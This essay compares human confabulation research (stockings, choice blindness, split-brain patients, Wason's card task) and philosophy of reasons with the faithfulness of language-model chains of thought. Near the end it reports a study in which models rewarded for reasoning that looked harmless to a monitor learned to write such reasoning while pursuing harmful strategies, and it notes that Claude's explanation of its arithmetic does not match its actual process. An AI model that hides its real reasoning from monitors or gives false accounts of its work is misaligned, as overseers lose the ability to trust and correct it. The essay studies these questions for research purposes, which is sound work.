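In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons a confabulation.

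Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually brushed a cord so that it swung, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the swinging cord hadn't.

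Other results are less clear-cut. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Asked why, students said things like "My mother uses Tide". About half of those who gave an expected answer would probably have given it anyway, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanations were wrong. "Ocean" and "moon" would hardly bring Tide to mind for someone who had never heard of it, so both the mother's detergent and the word pair may have been causes. Nisbett and Wilson partly concede this when they say that people may have been right to call some other influence more important.

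### Do people know more about themselves than an observer would?

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own feelings and behavior by applying common-sense theories about what usually causes them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may only be repeating a common belief about why people enjoy parties.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect people. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

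| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to matter, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argued that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows only the general situation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied nearly the same test to language models and found that a model's own explanations did only slightly better than other models'.

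The evidence about the job applicant is weaker than it looks in the table. Each correlation rests on only five details, so the low ones are very imprecise. The correlations also compare group averages, which can hide individuals who knew exactly what had swayed them. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests. Smith and Miller reanalyzed these data and found evidence that people had some access to their mental processes. They also objected that no result could refute the theory. Nisbett and Wilson do attribute wrong reports to a lack of access and correct ones to lucky guesses about the cause, but reports that were consistently more accurate than observers' guesses would have counted against them.

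Agreement with observers is ambiguous too, because even a person with perfect self-knowledge would agree with an observer who had a good theory. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) similarly argues that the comparison confounds tests of the hypothesis, and adds that the data don't hold up once one allows for participants responding to what they think the experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports.

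### A shovel for the chicken shed

Some of the clearest confabulations come from people whose surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of their brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and the right half saw a snowy scene. When he chose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

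Gazzaniga came to call the system that produces such stories the interpreter. The case shows that someone can explain an action fluently and sincerely without any information about its cause. But it concerns a small group of patients with unusual brains, and the speaking half of the brain had been cut off from the relevant information. In most people, that information can reach the speaking half, so we can't infer from this case how often they confabulate.

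A card trick produces something similar in ordinary people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which of the two was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps straight away and no more than 26% in total, including those reported only in an interview afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

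People explained the swapped choices as confidently, emotionally and specifically as their real ones. Some cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. These answers show that particular people's explanations were false, which the experiment with word pairs did not show. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held wasn't smiling. These people had kept some memory of their original reason, even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

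The effect also occurs with food and drink, not just faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. According to *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, later studies found that many people still missed such changes when researchers took attention, engagement and social pressure into account. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it.

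Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reports are what need explaining, but their results don't establish this. The swap gave people strong but false evidence about what they had chosen, and most of us would trust the photograph in our hand over a memory a few seconds old. People's explanations of real and swapped choices were similar, which shows that we can't recognise a true account by how convincing it sounds. It doesn't show how often people give false accounts when nobody has tricked them.

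### When people can report their own thinking

Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report information they were attending to, because it was in short-term memory. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. On this account, the people in the shop gave false reasons because they had never attended to the order of the stockings.

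Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head by carrying has to keep the 5 and the carried 1 in mind, so they should be able to report both if they think aloud. They probably couldn't say how they knew that 6 and 9 make 15, because the answer comes to mind without any steps they notice. Nisbett and Wilson make the same point with George Miller's example of a person who can give their mother's maiden name but can't say how they came up with it. So even an accurate human report covers some steps and leaves out the processes that produced them, much as a chain of thought can list intermediate sums without showing how the model got them.

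Ericsson and Simon also distinguish thinking aloud during a task from answering questions afterwards. Thinking aloud changes how people do a task only if the instructions make them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Answers given afterwards are less reliable because people forget, and because experimenters tend to ask "How did you do these tasks?" after many trials, which encourages people to give a general account. Practice makes reporting harder, because a routine that has become automatic leaves few intermediate results to report.

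They also suggest judging a report by how hard it would be to produce without remembering the process. People who merely agree that they broke a problem into smaller goals give weak evidence that they did, but if they immediately describe particular goals that suit the problem and match other evidence, their description is hard to explain except by memory. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is weak evidence by this test, because anyone who knows the schoolbook method could have written it without observing how Claude adds.

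Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson said their studies didn't rule out accurate reports of mental processes, for instance from people who were interrupted midway or coached to pay attention. They were writing mostly about why people chose something, whereas Ericsson and Simon's most reliable cases concern what people had in mind while they worked.

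### One process for choosing and another for justifying

In 1975, Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans asked whether the reasons people gave for their answers to a puzzle had produced those answers. The puzzle uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards might show D, K, 3 and 7, and people have to say which ones they need to turn over to test a rule.

In Wason's selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule about the letter on one side and the number on the other. If the rule is "If there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other", they should turn over D and 7, because only a D paired with another number would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. If the rule is "If there is a D on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other", most people still choose D and 3, which is now correct. In both cases they seem to pick the cards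 that the rule mentions. But they said they were trying to prove the rule false when they got the puzzle right, and true when they got it wrong. Wason and Evans concluded that one process had chosen the cards and another had supplied the justification.

This was an early version of dual-process theory, which became popular as the contrast between a fast System 1 and a slow System 2. Evans and Keith Stanovich gave a more careful version in 2013. Type 1 processes run on their own without working memory, the limited capacity for holding and manipulating information. Type 2 processes need working memory and let people think through hypothetical situations. A Type 1 process typically supplies a first answer, which Type 2 reasoning may accept, justify or replace.

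Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that the features usually attributed to intuitive thinking, such as being fast, unconscious and error-prone, don't reliably occur together. In 2011, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements can follow the same rules. Evans and Stanovich replied that only the role of working memory and the ability to run independently define the two types, and that the other features merely tend to go with them. This makes dual-process theory easier to defend, but we then can't tell from an answer's speed or confidence which type of process produced it.

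Even if the theory is right, not every justification is a rationalisation. Someone who does long division on paper reaches the answer through deliberate steps and can report them. In Wason and Evans's puzzle, by contrast, deliberate reasoning seems to have come too late to affect the answer.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in a 2011 article and their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, argue that we should expect this because reasoning mainly serves to justify ourselves and persuade others. On their view, people produce arguments for their own side with little scrutiny but examine other people's carefully. In a 2016 study, Mercier, Johansson, Hall and Emmanuel Trouche had people write arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice it was their own rejected the argument.

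That is good evidence that people are lenient towards their own arguments. It is weaker evidence about what reasoning is for, since people also reason alone to solve problems or make plans. The argument someone uses to persuade others may still be the one that convinced that person. Whether a reason justifies a decision is a separate question from whether it caused the decision.

### Having a reason and acting on it

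In the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that giving a reason shows why an action made sense without identifying its causes. Donald Davidson objected in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, Alice might have two reasons to go to the office, to read her e-mail and to talk to her assistant, but go for only one of them. On Davidson's view, the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to go.

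Davidson didn't think that people always know which reason caused their action. In one of his examples, you want to spare Charlie pain and also want him out of the way, and you may be wrong about which motive made you act. He also didn't think that the causal laws involved had to mention reasons. They might be laws about neurons, just as the physical laws by which a storm causes a flood don't mention storms. A reason can therefore be a real cause even though a complete account of the brain wouldn't use the word "reason".

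Davidson later noticed that a belief or desire can cause an action without being the reason for it. Suppose a climber wants to be free of the weight of another man on his rope and realises that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason, and philosophers still disagree about what else is needed. Similarly, a step that a model writes might help only in the way that filler dots do, in which case it affects the answer but isn't the model's reason for it.

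The psychological experiments cast much more doubt on people's knowledge of their reasons than on Davidson's distinction, which the experiments rely on. Researchers can say that the people in the shop were wrong about their reasons only because there is a fact about what influenced the choice, and the quality of the stockings didn't influence it.

The stockings raise a different problem, because their position influenced people's choice without being their reason for it. People had a reason to pick some pair, since an interviewer had asked them to, but probably no reason to prefer the one on the right. "What influenced you?" therefore has a true answer, while "What was your reason for choosing that pair over the others?" may not. If many everyday choices are like this, people often lack the single true reason that such questions assume, although their choices have definite causes. Someone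 with two motives for removing Charlie, either of which would have been enough, may also have acted on both rather than on a single true reason.

A deeper challenge comes from philosophy. Daniel Dennett argued that having a belief or a desire amounts to behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing it to you. If two sets of motives predicted everything you do equally well, he would deny that any further fact made one of them yours. You would then have no single true set of motives, and the same would apply to models. But none of the experiments supports this idea, since each found a difference in behaviour that the person's stated reason couldn't explain.

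### Should models have to meet a higher standard than people?

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people also leave influences out of their explanations. It compares written reasoning with the tools researchers use to look inside networks. Self-repair spoils many experiments with those tools, but nobody concludes the tools are worthless, so the author sees no reason to dismiss written reasoning just because it sometimes misleads.

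Comparing models with people is a fair defence of explanations that leave things out, but a much weaker defence of false ones. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, we don't expect a full account of what happened in her brain. But researchers do send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the name changes the decision, "lack of experience" was at best an incomplete explanation, and the fact that people are generally bad at knowing their own reasons would not excuse it. Adding a professor's hint to a model's prompt tests the model's explanation in the same way.

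Barez and colleagues nevertheless argue for holding models to a higher standard than people, partly because in critical fields people can check human claims against other evidence, such as official documents and licences, whereas researchers and companies often use a chain of thought without any such check. That criticism of current practice is right, but a doctor's licence is evidence of her competence and doesn't show why she made a particular diagnosis. Models are easier to test in one way. Researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times with a hint and a hundred times without it, whereas a doctor would remember the first time, which is partly why Nisbett and Wilson had to compare groups of people.

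Barez and colleagues also argue that people don't normally receive training that separates what they think from what they say, whereas a model can. They cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which models rewarded for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor learned to write such reasoning while still pursuing harmful strategies. People face some similar pressure, because children learn early which excuses adults accept, and if Mercier and Sperber are right, the need to look justified shaped human reasoning from the start. Still, a developer can apply this pressure far more systematically, and to a system that then talks to millions of people. Developers can also train models to be more open about their reasoning, as Hase and Potts did by training them to admit the influence of a hint.

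The remaining argument from Barez and colleagues is that law and morality prevent us from inspecting people's thoughts at will, while researchers are free to inspect a model's activations. This makes it reasonable to demand more checking of models if the methods work, though Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the detailed ones scale poorly. But being able to check an explanation doesn't change what makes it true, and a confabulation about stockings was false even before anyone ran the experiment.

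Another difference favours models, which can carry forward only what their text preserves, whereas people can think silently between spoken sentences. On a problem long enough to need written steps, a model's reasoning is therefore closer to the working a person does on paper than to their later memory of it.

Models compare worst with people when they explain an answer afterwards. In Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people explain themselves using common-sense theories about people, and they are often right because those theories fit them fairly well. A model learns the same theories from human writing and applies them to itself. An adult who added 36 and 59 on paper probably did carry the 1, but Claude gave the same explanation even though it adds in a different way.
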